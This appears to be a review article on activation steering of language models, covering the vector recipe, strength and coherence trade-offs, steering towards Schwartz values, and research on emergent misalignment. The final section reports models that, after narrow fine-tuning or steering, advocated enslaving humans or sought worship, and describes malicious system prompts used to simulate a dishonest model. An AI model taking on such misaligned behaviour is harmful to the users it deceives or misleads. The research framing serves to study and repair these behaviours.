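# Activation steering for specific values and for general alignment of language models

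## How activation steering works, and what counts as a narrow or a general target

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves by adding a vector (a list of numbers) to the model's internal calculations as it produces each word. Developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it further, which alters its weights (the numbers it learned in training), or by giving it different instructions. Steering leaves the weights and instructions unchanged, so removing the vector restores the model's original behaviour. Researchers have used such vectors to make models more or less flattering, truthful, cheerful or willing to refuse a request.

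Researchers disagree about how far activation steering can go towards alignment, which means getting a model to behave acceptably. Niranjan, Jaidka and Yeo (2025) concluded in *On the Limitations of Steering in Language Model Alignment* that steering vectors look promising for specific jobs such as instilling a value, but may not be a robust foundation for aligning a model in general. Some researchers report that steering can restore good behaviour broadly, while others find it unreliable even for a single trait. Who is right depends partly on what a steering vector does inside a model, and partly on what "specific" and "general" mean.

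### Activations and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts each next token from the ones before it. It converts every token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a result from this list and those of earlier tokens, then adds the result to the list. The running total is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is an activation. In GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, an activation has 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, the model turns the activation into a probability for every token it could write next. Because layers add to the stream rather than overwrite it, later layers also receive anything inserted partway through.

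The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why adding a vector to a model's activations can steer its output. It holds that a model encodes a concept such as sentiment or truthfulness as a direction in its activation space, so moving an activation along that direction gives the output more of the concept. Steering with one fixed vector also requires that the direction stay roughly the same from one text to the next, and that distance along it track how strongly the concept is present. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, argue that an approximation is good enough, because steering only needs places in the model where an addition has predictable effects. However, there is evidence that some traits do not follow a straight line well.

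### The recipe

The standard method grew out of three pieces of work. In one of them, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced Activation Addition, which needs only one pair of prompts. They ran a model on "Love" and on "Hate", subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations, and added the difference to the model's activations while it continued some other text. Given the opening "I hate you because", the steered model continued with a declaration of love. A similar vector for weddings, added at the best layer, raised the share of GPT-2 XL's completions that used wedding words from about 2% to over 90%.

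*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used hundreds of pairs of examples instead of one, so that incidental differences in wording average out. The 2024 conference version lists Panickssery under the surname Rimsky. Chen and colleagues (2025) automated the writing of the examples and called their vectors persona vectors.

The method starts with contrast pairs, each made of two texts that are as alike as possible except that only one shows the target trait. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions with the answer already filled in, so the two texts differed only in whether they ended in "A" or "B". The persona-vector version matches the texts less closely. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, used it for 36 writing styles. A strong model, Claude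 3.7 Sonnet, wrote instructions that elicit or suppress each style, along with everyday questions such as what makes a good cup of coffee. The model to be steered then answered the questions under both kinds of instruction, and they discarded answers that didn't follow the instructions.

The negative text can show the opposite of the trait or merely its absence. This choice matters because the direction from prejudiced to impartial may differ from the direction from neutral to impartial.

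Next, the researcher runs the model over all the texts and saves its activations at a chosen layer. Panickssery and colleagues saved the activation at the answer letter. Persona vectors use the average over every token in the response. The steering vector is then the difference of the two means:

v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

Researchers must still choose the layer and the strength, alpha. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer of Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and found the largest effects around layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter version and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion one. According to *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), the most common way to choose the strength is a grid search, in which researchers try a fixed set of values and keep the one whose outputs people or another model score highest.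 For each trait, Subbiah and colleagues tried whole numbers from 1 to 5 on five sample questions, then refined the best one in steps of 0.1.

The last step is the steering itself. At each token the model generates, the researcher replaces the activation h with

h′ = h + αv

and lets the remaining layers run as usual. A positive alpha strengthens the trait and a negative one weakens it. On questions about corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction or modification, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57 without steering. Panickssery and colleagues raised this to 0.83 with a multiplier of 1 and lowered it to 0.45 with a multiplier of −1. The same multipliers did little for sycophancy, where the unsteered figure was 0.63 and both of them reduced it slightly.

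Fixed steering applies the same vector at the same strength to every token and every input, while adaptive steering adjusts the strength based on the current activation or input.

### A worked example

Niranjan and colleagues steered GPT-2 XL with a vector built from the contrast between "impartial" and "prejudiced". Suppose, to keep the arithmetic short, that an activation had three numbers and not 1,600. Say the mean activation for impartial answers is (1.0, 0.5, 0.2) and the mean for prejudiced answers is (0.2, 0.5, 0.6). Then

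v = (1.0 − 0.2, 0.5 − 0.5, 0.2 − 0.6) = (0.8, 0, −0.4)

The middle number cancels because it is the same in both means. Anything the two sets of texts share, such as topic or grammar, cancels the same way, so closely matched pairs make better vectors.

Now a new prompt arrives, and the model's activation for the current token is h = (0.3, 1.0, 0.5). With alpha at 2,

h′ = (0.3 + 1.6, 1.0 + 0, 0.5 − 0.8) = (1.9, 1.0, −0.3)

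Later layers extract information from an activation largely by taking weighted sums of its numbers. Suppose the sum with weights (1, 0, 0) represents impartiality, and the sum with weights (0, 1, 1) represents something unrelated, perhaps how formal the text should be. Steering raises the first from 0.3 to 1.9, as intended, but also lowers the second from 1.5 to 0.7.

The second change was an unintended side effect, which occurred because v has a −0.4 in the third position and the formality reading depends on that position. In general, a reading with weights r changes by α(v · r), where v · r is the sum of the products of matching entries. The side effect is zero only if v and r are at right angles, and otherwise it grows in proportion to α. At α = 5, the impartiality reading would be 4.3 and the formality reading −0.5.

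The size of the change to an activation is alpha times the length of v, so it can't be judged from alpha alone. Here v has length 0.89, so an alpha of 2 moves the activation by 1.79, more than the activation's original length of 1.16. Niranjan and colleagues used alphas of 3, 8 and 11 for three value vectors at three different layers of GPT-2 XL, and we can't tell from those alphas alone which vector changed the activations most.

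### Why strength costs coherence

A second prompt has activation (0.9, −0.2, 0.4), which points in quite a different direction from the first. The cosine of the angle between them is 0.23, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means right angles. Adding 20v to both raises the cosine to 0.998. Transformers rescale activations before using them, which preserves mostly their direction. Since the two activations now have nearly the same direction, the steering vector has obscured the question in each prompt.

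Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) proved in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* that as the steering strength alpha grows without limit, a transformer's next-token probabilities come to depend only on the steering vector v and not on the prompt. When they steered models towards joy at a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

The useful range lies well below that. In a simplified model where every token belongs to exactly one concept, Taimeskhanov and colleagues showed that as the steering strength alpha increases, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the target peak earlier than the target's own tokens. This leaves a range of alpha, which they call a "sweet spot", where the target's tokens are becoming more probable and the output has not yet collapsed onto a few words. The position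 of this range varies with the prompt.

They also derived the cost at small strengths. Cross-entropy, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rises by approximately

½ · Σⱼ πⱼ · Varⱼ(M) · α²

where πⱼ is how often context j occurs and Varⱼ(M) is the variance, over the possible next tokens, of M. M measures how much likelier a token is after the positive texts than after the negative ones. Tests on real models showed the same U-shaped curve around zero. From this Taimeskhanov and colleagues conclude that steering always degrades overall performance. That sounds worse than it is. A model that already predicts its training text as well as it can will predict that text worse after almost any change, including a welcome one. The square is the more practical part of the result: halving a small alpha cuts this cost to about a quarter, while the push towards the target only halves.

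Generated text can quickly become incoherent as steering strength increases. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that when vectors were added at the first sixteen layers of Qwen3.5-27B, all 313 answers were coherent at strength 1, but only 63 were at strength 3 and only 4 at strength 5. Steering sixteen layers at once is a strong intervention, so these strengths do not carry over to steering a single layer. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a milder version of the same pattern over strengths from 1 to 20. Expression of the trait peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence dropped throughout. A minority of traits, mostly related to formatting or style, benefited from stronger steering.

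In these experiments, an LLM judge assesses whether text is "coherent". The judge is another language model that scores each answer using a written guide. Judges score how strongly the trait shows, and usually give a separate score for coherence, meaning how fluent and well formed the text is. Both scales commonly run from 0 to 100, but some papers use others. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate behaviour from 1 to 10. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini give 0, 1 or 2 each for the target concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. They combined the three scores with a harmonic mean and set the total to zero if any score was zero, so fluent text that ignored the question received no credit.

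The cut-off for coherence is a convention. Chen and colleagues generally used 50 out of 100, while Subbiah and colleagues used a stricter 75, which by itself would lead them to choose milder steering strengths. Judges have also been checked more thoroughly for some traits than for others. Chen and colleagues compared their judge with human ratings for evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and later work has applied the same judge to rhyme and emoji. Subbiah and colleagues used one trait judge to filter the examples, tune the strength and score the result, so they describe their scores in that setting as a best case.

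Coherence scores catch something that older tests miss. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that declines in knowledge or fluency on standard measures could not predict the loss of coherence under steering. The loss also set in sooner when the vector pushed a model towards an extreme persona than when it pushed the model back towards neutral. But a fluent answer can score high on coherence and still be false.

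### How prompting and fine-tuning differ

Prompting changes the model's input, for example by putting "be impartial" before the user's question. It leaves the weights unchanged, but its effect depends on phrasing, and because words are discrete, a developer can't directly ask for 1.3 times as much impartiality. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model on examples until it produces the wanted behaviour without being prompted. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to them. Ostermann and colleagues compare the three methods to ways of changing a traveller's path through hilly country: fine-tuning reshapes the land, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the traveller on the way.

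Steering with the recipe above needs no training. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Steering does need access to the model's internals, which companies that sell models over the internet generally do not give customers. Developers can combine all three methods.

Steering is closely related to fine-tuning. Turner and colleagues describe steering vectors as "virtual bias terms", a bias being a constant that a layer adds regardless of its input. Adding a fixed vector at every token has the same effect as editing one bias. Steering differs from fine-tuning in how the researcher finds the vector, how easily the change can be removed, and how little it can express. A fixed vector adds the same constant whatever the input, while fine-tuning can adjust millions of weights so that the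 model responds differently to different inputs. Turner and colleagues doubted that their method could teach a model a new skill. Ostermann and colleagues recommend changing weights when the new behaviour should be global and lasting, and steering when it should be local, conditional or temporary. Under that advice, researchers would use training for general alignment.

### Narrow and general targets

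A narrow target is one named trait, value or tone, such as impartiality or a formal tone, for which someone can write contrast pairs in advance. General alignment means acceptable behaviour across many tasks and values at once, including in cases nobody listed beforehand.

Values make awkward narrow targets because they are related to one another. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged basic human values in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones opposite. According to the chapter *Schwartz Value Theory*, the original ten values fall into two main oppositions. Power, achievement and hedonism oppose benevolence and universalism, while self-direction and stimulation oppose tradition, conformity and security. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) uses a refined version with 19 values. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses 20, spaced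 18 degrees apart, and takes the cosine of the angle between two values as their predicted similarity, which is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter-circle apart and −1 for opposites. If steering vectors matched the theory, steering towards self-direction would weaken conformity, and this would follow from what the values mean rather than from a fault in the vector.

People debating narrow and general targets also conflate two kinds of breadth: how many traits the developer wants, and how many kinds of task a trait has to hold in. Subbiah and colleagues tested these separately, by applying up to four vectors at a time and by moving vectors to new writing tasks.

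| | One kind of task | Many kinds of task |
|---|---|---|
| **One trait** | A formal tone in emails | Honesty in every setting |
| **Many traits** | News summaries with similes, ampersands, numbered steps and a children's-book style | General alignment |

Honesty in every setting is a single trait, as a formal tone is, but it is a general target because it has to hold across very different situations. A vector built from honest and dishonest answers to trivia questions would also have to work when the model is summarising a contract, reporting on its own failed attempt at a task, or telling a user that a business plan is bad. Turner and colleagues speculated that later methods might find some analogue of a "Be helpful" vector. Helpfulness also covers many situations, including some where it conflicts with honesty, and no set of contrast pairs could list them all.

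Niranjan and colleagues contrasted value alignment with general-purpose alignment, and said steering is weakest in "complex scenarios". Moving from one value to all of them adds traits, whereas a more complex scenario makes the task harder for the same trait, so a vector could handle either change and fail at the other.

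## The view that steering suits specific values but not alignment in general

This view comes from a short proof of concept in which Niranjan and colleagues tried to reduce demographic bias in GPT-2 XL by steering it towards equality, impartiality and non-partisanship. They based their conclusion on three published pairs of completions, each with and without steering. That is too little evidence to settle the question, but there is a better argument for the same conclusion in the arithmetic of steering, and later experiments on human values test part of it.

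### The experiment on GPT-2 XL

Niranjan and colleagues used a task unrelated to bias to decide where to add their vectors. In this task, the model sees several words with their opposites and must then give the opposite of a new word. They also made corrupted prompts, which hide the task by giving unrelated words as the answers. They copied activations from a run on an intact prompt into a run on a corrupted one and measured how far the probability of the correct opposite recovered. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. The researchers tested one head at a time, switching off the others in the same layer, and chose layers 3, 8 and 18 based on the results.

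Niranjan and colleagues used GPT-4 to write the pairs of opposed concepts for the steering vectors. They added the equality vector at layer 8 with a strength of 3, the impartiality vector at layer 18 with a strength of 11, and the non-partisanship vector at layer 3 with a strength of 8. They found these strengths by trial and error. Their test prompts featured five invented people who differed in ethnicity, gender and religion. Each published example used two of the vectors together.

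In the hiring example, a Christian recruiter chooses between Sean Morgan, a Christian man, and Maria Antonella Estupinan, an agnostic woman. Without steering, GPT-2 XL had the recruiter hire "the Christian candidate" and remarked on the importance of the church. With the equality and impartiality vectors, it had the recruiter hire "her because she is the best candidate for the job". Niranjan and colleagues count this as a success because the stated reason changed from religion to merit.

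The prompt in the court example stops mid-sentence, just as it is about to say what became evident during the trial of Farooq Hassan. The unsteered model described him as a serious threat who had taken part in violent incidents, including a knife assault. When steered towards non-partisanship and equality, it wrote that he was not a party to the lawsuit and had not known it existed, and that the court had too little evidence to proceed. Niranjan and colleagues call this an overcorrection, in which the model removed a bias by distorting the facts.

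The last example is a student election between Kwame Matthews, an atheist African American, and Lucy Fen Xiu, a Buddhist from East Asia. The unsteered model made Fen Xiu the winner and gave her a short acceptance speech. Steered with the non-partisanship and impartiality vectors, the model wrote that the students elected the university's first female president. It then named the winner as Kwame Matthews, "a black student" and the first Asian-American woman to hold the post.

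### What the three examples can support

Niranjan and colleagues did not score any steered text, so there is no estimate of how often steering helped, overcorrected or produced nonsense. GPT-2 XL's output is partly random, so Estupinan might also have got the job in another sample from the unsteered model. The researchers also didn't try a random vector of the same length, which would have shown whether any disturbance of that size changes who gets the job. Because every example combined two vectors, neither the success nor the failures can be attributed to a single vector.

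The failures are hard to interpret. Niranjan and colleagues fault the court completion for clearing Hassan despite evidence against him, but the prompt contains no such evidence. The knife attack comes from the unsteered completion. The steered completion does wrongly make a man on trial a stranger to his own case, but that looks more like incoherence than an excess of fairness. In the election example, the unsteered completion shows no obvious bias, so steering had little to correct. GPT-2 XL also often contradicts itself without steering, so one muddled paragraph is weak evidence against the vectors.

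Even taken at face value, the examples give no firm support for either half of the conclusion. All three vectors target specific values, where steering is supposed to be promising, yet steering failed in two of the three cases. Niranjan and colleagues did not test general alignment. They attribute the election failure to a complex context, but they report a success on the hiring prompt, which also describes two people by gender and religion.

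Niranjan and colleagues also describe GPT-2 XL as a transformer with 28 layers and 16 attention heads per layer. Radford, Wu and colleagues, who introduced the model in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, give it 48 layers, and a configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, lists 25 heads. The figures of 28 and 16 match GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) used GPT-J in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* for an earlier causal analysis of the same opposite-word task, so the figures may have come from there. Niranjan and colleagues also say that GPT-2 XL matches the setup of Panickssery and colleagues, but that group steered Llama 2, and Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2 XL.

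The number of layers matters because layer 18 is 38% of the way through a 48-layer model but 64% of the way through a 28-layer one. Todd and colleagues found that adding a vector for a task worked best in the early and middle layers and did almost nothing in the late ones. In either model, the heads that help produce an opposite word may not be the ones that carry impartiality.

### One push for every input

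A better argument for the view starts from the fact that adding a fixed vector v, scaled by α, to a model's activations changes a weighted sum of them with weights w by the same amount, α(v · w), for every input.

Suppose one such sum measures a model's tendency to refuse a request, and the model refuses whenever the sum is above zero. A question about how to kill a frozen computer process scores 0.4, so the model wrongly refuses. A request for a phishing email scores −0.3, so the model wrongly helps. Correcting both errors requires lowering the first score by at least 0.4 and raising the second by more than 0.3. A fixed vector can't do this because it adds the same number to both scores.

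Steering with a fixed vector in effect moves the threshold at which the model refuses, but doesn't change how the model ranks requests by danger. If the model rates a harmless request as more dangerous than a harmful one, no threshold separates them correctly. Changing the vector's strength doesn't fix this, and neither does adding more fixed vectors at the same layer, because their sum is another fixed vector.

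A fixed vector can therefore correct a model's errors only when most of them are in the same direction. Many narrow targets meet this condition. For example, a developer who wants formal emails wants all of them to be more formal. Good conduct more often depends on the case. Whether a model should agree with a user, for instance, depends on whether the user is right. In the hiring example, the model should have paid less attention to religion, but in the court example it should have kept paying attention to who was on trial.

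However, the condition doesn't exactly separate narrow targets from general ones. Refusal is a single trait, and it still needs pushes in both directions. But if all of a model's faults came from one source, a single push might correct them, however many tasks they affected.

Evidence from narrow targets supports this reading. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2026) steered Llama 2 on 36 sets of two-option questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable where the examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering direction. Braun concluded that a constant shift is too simple to capture behaviours that a model represents non-linearly. *IDEEA* (2026) likewise calls using the same direction for every input a central limitation of the standard method, and proposes making the direction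 depend on the input. If they are right, the problem with fixed vectors affects some single traits as well as alignment in general.

### Targets nobody has named

Another argument is that people must name a trait before they can write the contrast pairs used to make its steering vector, and they cannot name the relevant traits for the unforeseen situations that general alignment has to cover.

Naming the trait isn't always enough either. In *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for sentences for and against "security" in Schwartz's sense, which covers safety, harmony and stability. Many of the positive sentences were about digital and financial security, which the negative ones hardly mentioned. Of the 25 most frequent words in the positive sentences, 22 were not among the 25 most frequent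 in the negative ones. A vector built from these sentences would partly encode a topic. When Jin and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each positive sentence into a negative one with the same setting and grammar, the number of unmatched words fell to 8.

As it stands, though, the argument about unnamed targets would also count against fine-tuning, which uses a finite set of examples that someone chose in advance. Developers rely on fine-tuning because models extend what they learn to new cases. Steering vectors might also work in new cases. Whether they do so less well than training is an empirical question, and Subbiah and colleagues' tests on new writing tasks are relevant to it.

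Another reply is based on theories of values. If a short list of values covers most of what motivates people, a developer could name those values without specifying individual situations. Jin and colleagues cite work suggesting that values can help anticipate risks in language models that nobody has identified yet. Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, chose values for a similar reason. Psychologists regard values as stable across situations, so a person's values should still apply to a question that person has never asked.

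But Schwartz's list describes what people care about and doesn't sort it into good and bad. A model that follows the priorities of a user who prizes dominance over other people could give advice that harms those people. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also warn that text written to suit someone's values is likely to be more persuasive to that person, whatever the writer's purpose. General alignment therefore requires more than covering every value on the list, because someone must also decide which values should prevail, and when.

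### Where the fixed-shift argument can fail

The calculation with α(v · w) applies to sums taken directly from the steered activation. Later layers are nonlinear, so adding the same steering vector can change their outputs differently for different inputs.

Todd and colleagues give a clear example. Suppose a constant vector v turned the representation of any word into that of its opposite. Then

big + v = small and small + v = big

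Substituting one equation into the other gives 2v = 0, so v would have to be zero and "big" would have to equal "small". The refusal example has the same obstacle, because two inputs need opposite shifts. Yet Todd and colleagues found a fixed vector that makes a model produce opposites. They took the ten attention heads in GPT-J that mattered most across a range of tasks, averaged each head's output over prompts that demonstrated opposites, and summed the averages. Adding this sum about a third of the way through the model produced the right opposite for 48% of words given without any examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. Given "When I think of the word X, it usually means", the model produced the opposite of X 68% of the time with the vector and 0.3% of the time without it.

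The same vector had almost no effect when Todd and colleagues added it in the late layers. If it simply moved one word's representation to another's, it should have worked there too. They infer that the vector triggers a computation in the middle layers that works out which opposite is needed, which is why they call it a function vector.

Todd and colleagues scored the vector only on words that GPT-J already got right after seeing ten worked examples, so the vector was triggering an ability the model already had. By analogy, a fixed vector could work for alignment, making a model refuse the phishing email and answer the question about the frozen process, if the model already had a general procedure for telling them apart and one vector could trigger it. The linear argument can't rule this out, but success with opposites, plurals and capital cities doesn't show that such a procedure exists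 for good conduct.

The other way round the argument is to drop the assumption that the push is constant. Jin and colleagues' method, controlled value vector activation, does this in two steps. A separate model first estimates whether the user's question concerns the target value at all, and if it doesn't, the method leaves the activations alone. This step is called the gate. For questions that pass it, a linear classifier with weights w and offset b estimates the probability that the current activation h expresses the value. If the probability is below a chosen level P₀, the method adds the steering vector v with strength

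α = (logit(P₀) − w · h − b) / (w · v)

where logit(P₀) is the classifier score that corresponds to a probability of P₀. This is the smallest push that brings the activation up to the chosen level. An activation that already expresses the value gets no push, and one that is far from expressing it gets a large one.

Jin and colleagues tested the gate's effect on Llama-2-7b-chat using four subjects they considered unrelated to the values, taken from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The unsteered model scored 0.476. Steering without the gate lowered the score to 0.272, close to the 0.25 expected from guessing on four-option questions. With the gate, the steered model scored 0.455. The test covered only four subjects, but it shows that steering for one value can severely impair unrelated work when no gate switches it off.

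Adaptive steering of this kind is central to the case for using steering more broadly. The formula moves activations towards the value or leaves them unchanged, but never moves them away from it. A method that pushed some requests towards refusal and others away from it would need a gate to distinguish them, such as a request for a phishing email from a question about a frozen process. A gate that could do this would have solved much of the problem before any steering took place.

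### How well steering works for values

The claim that steering suits specific values has better evidence than the three completions from GPT-2 XL. Jin and colleagues tested their method, controlled activation, on the ten original Schwartz values, with 100 contrast pairs and 100 open-ended questions for each value. One question was whether to celebrate traditional holidays at the expense of more personal or modern ones. Three people judged a sample of answers from Llama-2-7b-chat and found that the model prioritized the target value in 79% to 87% of answers with controlled activation, 47% to 52% with the standard method of Panickssery and colleagues, and 30% to 43% with a prompt. They rated at least 99% of the answers from controlled activation as fluent, against about 86% with the standard method, which in one example made the model repeatedly write "holays" for "holidays".

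The method also worked on a model prompted to play someone who violates the value, so it can override an instruction. But the comparison with prompting was an easy one, because the prompt only included a statement that the model had a high level of the value, a definition of the value and the question. GPT-4o had also written both the contrast pairs and the test questions, so the test was close to the material used to make the vectors. Jin and colleagues steered towards one value at a time. Their preliminary attempts to combine several values with chosen weights gave poorer results.

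Poole and Jahanbakhsh set a harder test, in which a model had to reflect a particular person's priorities. They took 959 people from a nationally representative US survey, who had completed a 57-item questionnaire on the 19 refined Schwartz values, and selected 152 profiles that differed from one another as much as possible. They also had language models write 1,501 requests for advice in which two values conflict. In one, someone has won a six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors, but older neighbours and a sister with newborn twins rely on their help.

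For each request, a language model rated how relevant each of the 19 values was. Poole and Jahanbakhsh multiplied these ratings by the user's own scores and took the two values with the highest products as targets. They then compared three ways of conveying the targets to Llama-3.1-8B: adding the steering vectors for the two values, describing the values in a targeted prompt, and using LoRA add-ons trained on pairs of better and worse answers. They also combined the prompt with each of the other two methods.

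Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored how strongly each answer expressed each value. Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared the resulting ranking of values with the user's own, using a rank correlation that is 1 when the two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are reversed. GPT-4o separately rated how well the reasoning supported the advice, on a scale from 1 to 5. The main test paired all 152 profiles with 132 requests held back from training, which gave 20,064 answers for each personalised method. They repeated the test on Qwen3-8B with less tuning.

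| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: match with user's values | Llama-3.1-8B: logic (1–5) | Qwen3-8B: match with user's values | Qwen3-8B: logic (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 0.131 | 4.00 | 0.096 | 4.07 |
| Prompt with all 19 values | 0.292 | 3.64 | 0.399 | 2.90 |
| Steering | 0.336 | 3.46 | 0.343 | 3.24 |
| Targeted prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 | 0.541 | 3.49 |
| LoRA | 0.377 | 3.70 | 0.249 | 3.98 |
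| Steering and targeted prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 | 0.543 | 2.74 |
| LoRA and targeted prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 | 0.593 | 3.30 |

Steering clearly moved Llama towards the users' values. The design also guards against a weakness in the GPT-2 XL experiment. Different users received different vectors for the same request, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh scored each answer against that user's profile. A vector that only disturbed the model or made every answer bolder would be unlikely to bring answers closer to the profiles of 152 very different people.

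On Llama, however, the targeted prompt matched users' values slightly better than steering and lowered the logic score by much less, about 0.2 points compared with 0.5. Adding steering to the prompt raised the match by another 0.106 but lowered the logic score to 3.16, the lowest of any method. On Qwen, the same addition raised the match by only 0.002 and lowered the logic score by 0.74. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suggest that Qwen follows explicit instructions so well that the other methods could add little. AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning on a wider range of concepts.

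The fall in logic may be smaller than these figures. When 52 people rated a sample of the answers, they gave LoRA with the prompt 3.88, while the model judge gave the same sample 3.41. The human raters didn't see any steered answers, so the scores for steering come only from the judge. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the judge marks down answers that put the user's own interests first. With the targeted prompt alone, such answers scored 3.68, against 3.86 for answers that favoured social values. But that gap of 0.18 is too small to explain the whole drop under steering, which was 0.5 points without the prompt and 0.8 with it.

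The answers to the residency request show what the judge may have been noticing. The user valued achievement and self-direction, and every method that used the value profile recommended going, while the unpersonalised model recommended staying. The answer with steering alone praised the opportunity but warned that taking it could make it "harder to break back into the market with fresh ideas". The answer with both steering and the prompt warned that staying with the residency might mean missing the chance to create something important, then gave this as the reason to choose the residency. This is a milder version of the contradiction in the student election, in a newer, instruction-tuned model.

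Poole and Jahanbakhsh steered at a constant strength, but they had a language model decide which values were relevant to each request instead of applying one fixed vector to everything. They did not steer requests that had no bearing on values. Their result therefore supports steering towards specific values when something selects those values. The selection was useful in itself, since on Llama the prompt with two selected values scored 0.372, against 0.292 for the prompt with all 19.

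They also used at most two vectors at once. With more, each vector's effect tended to weaken and the text was more likely to become unstable or incoherent. Two vectors were enough for requests built around a conflict between two values, but a person's profile has 19 values. Subbiah and colleagues' work on writing styles tests more directly how many vectors can be applied to a model at once.

Some values were harder to match than others. On Llama with steering alone, the match was 0.47 for users who valued tradition most, but only 0.24 for those who put achievement first, 0.22 for control over resources, and 0.15 for dominance. Jin and colleagues also had less success with power than with other values, whether they used their own method or the alternatives. Poole and Jahanbakhsh's explanation is that developers have trained these models to be cautious and considerate, so self-interested priorities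 go against the models' defaults.

The gains from steering suggest that the vectors only partly explain the gap between social and self-interested values. For users who prized dominance, the match with the unsteered model was −0.04, meaning that its priorities ran slightly against theirs. Steering raised that match by 0.19, compared with an average gain of 0.21 across all users. The gain was 0.26 for users who prized resources but only 0.13 for those who prized achievement, the smallest of any group. A similar gap appeared with the targeted prompt on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a Google model that Poole and Jahanbakhsh could not steer because they had no access to its activations.

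## The view that steering can restore alignment broadly

The more optimistic view of steering grew out of research on emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025, when they trained a model to write insecure code and it also advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice unrelated to programming. Other groups have since produced the same effect with harmful medical, legal and financial advice. Such broad effects from narrow training suggest that a single internal change may be responsible, in which case steering with one vector might reverse it.

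### One direction behind many kinds of bad behaviour

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured emergent misalignment in four open models. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or computer security, then asked it eight open-ended questions, 30 times each. A judge rated between 17% and 35% of the answers as both coherent and misaligned. When the models were fine-tuned on good answers about the same subjects, the figure never exceeded 0.4%.

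Soligo and colleagues found in 2025 that separately fine-tuned models develop similar directions for misalignment, even when the harmful training data differ, according to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (Haseeb and Tahir, 2026). Adding such a direction to a model's activations made it misbehave, and removing the direction suppressed the misbehaviour. A direction taken from one fine-tuned model also worked on others.

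Haseeb and Tahir looked for the parts of the model behind this shared direction. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-3B, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme-sports recommendations, and ranked 368 attention heads by how much each moved the model towards misalignment. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. The researchers then replaced the outputs of each version's top five heads with those of the original model. Misaligned answers fell from 39% to 23% for the medical version, from 51% to 13% for the financial one and from 42% to 11% for the sports one. When they replaced random heads in the same layers instead, the rates were 34%, 55% and 43%. The test had only nine prompts, and all three versions came from the same small model.

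Steering along the direction can also be enough to cause broad misalignment without changing the model's weights. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* reports that steering Qwen3.5-27B with a vector derived from one narrow subject raised the rate of harmful answers in all 16 categories of request tested. Without steering, the rate was close to zero. Vectors from three other narrow subjects had a similar effect.

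However, there may be more than one such direction. Vetter and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, each with its own direction. They picked about 30 suspicious-looking features per model and steered aligned models with them one at a time. About a fifth of these features caused misalignment, while randomly chosen features almost never did. One feature in Gemma 3 27B produced misalignment in 62% of answers, more than any of the harmful fine-tuning had. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 9B led to different kinds of misconduct on the same prompt: a wish to be worshipped by the whole world, rigid moral rules about gender, and calls for mass mobilization.

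Vetter and colleagues also tried to repair the misaligned models. Steering away from the worship feature cut misalignment in Gemma 2 to around 1%, whichever of the three subjects had caused it. But the features that were best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 failed to repair those models across all three subjects. Vetter and colleagues suggest that a feature repairs a model best when it matches the cause of that model's misbehaviour. If so, a developer needs some idea of the cause before choosing a vector.

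### Three ways to push towards honesty

The strongest results for broad repair come from Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They wanted a defence that would correct a model regardless of what had caused its misalignment, and they thought steering could provide one partly because of the shared misalignment direction. To build and compare their methods, they simulated misalignment in Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B with a malicious system prompt, meaning standing instructions that tell the model to be dishonest or dismissive.

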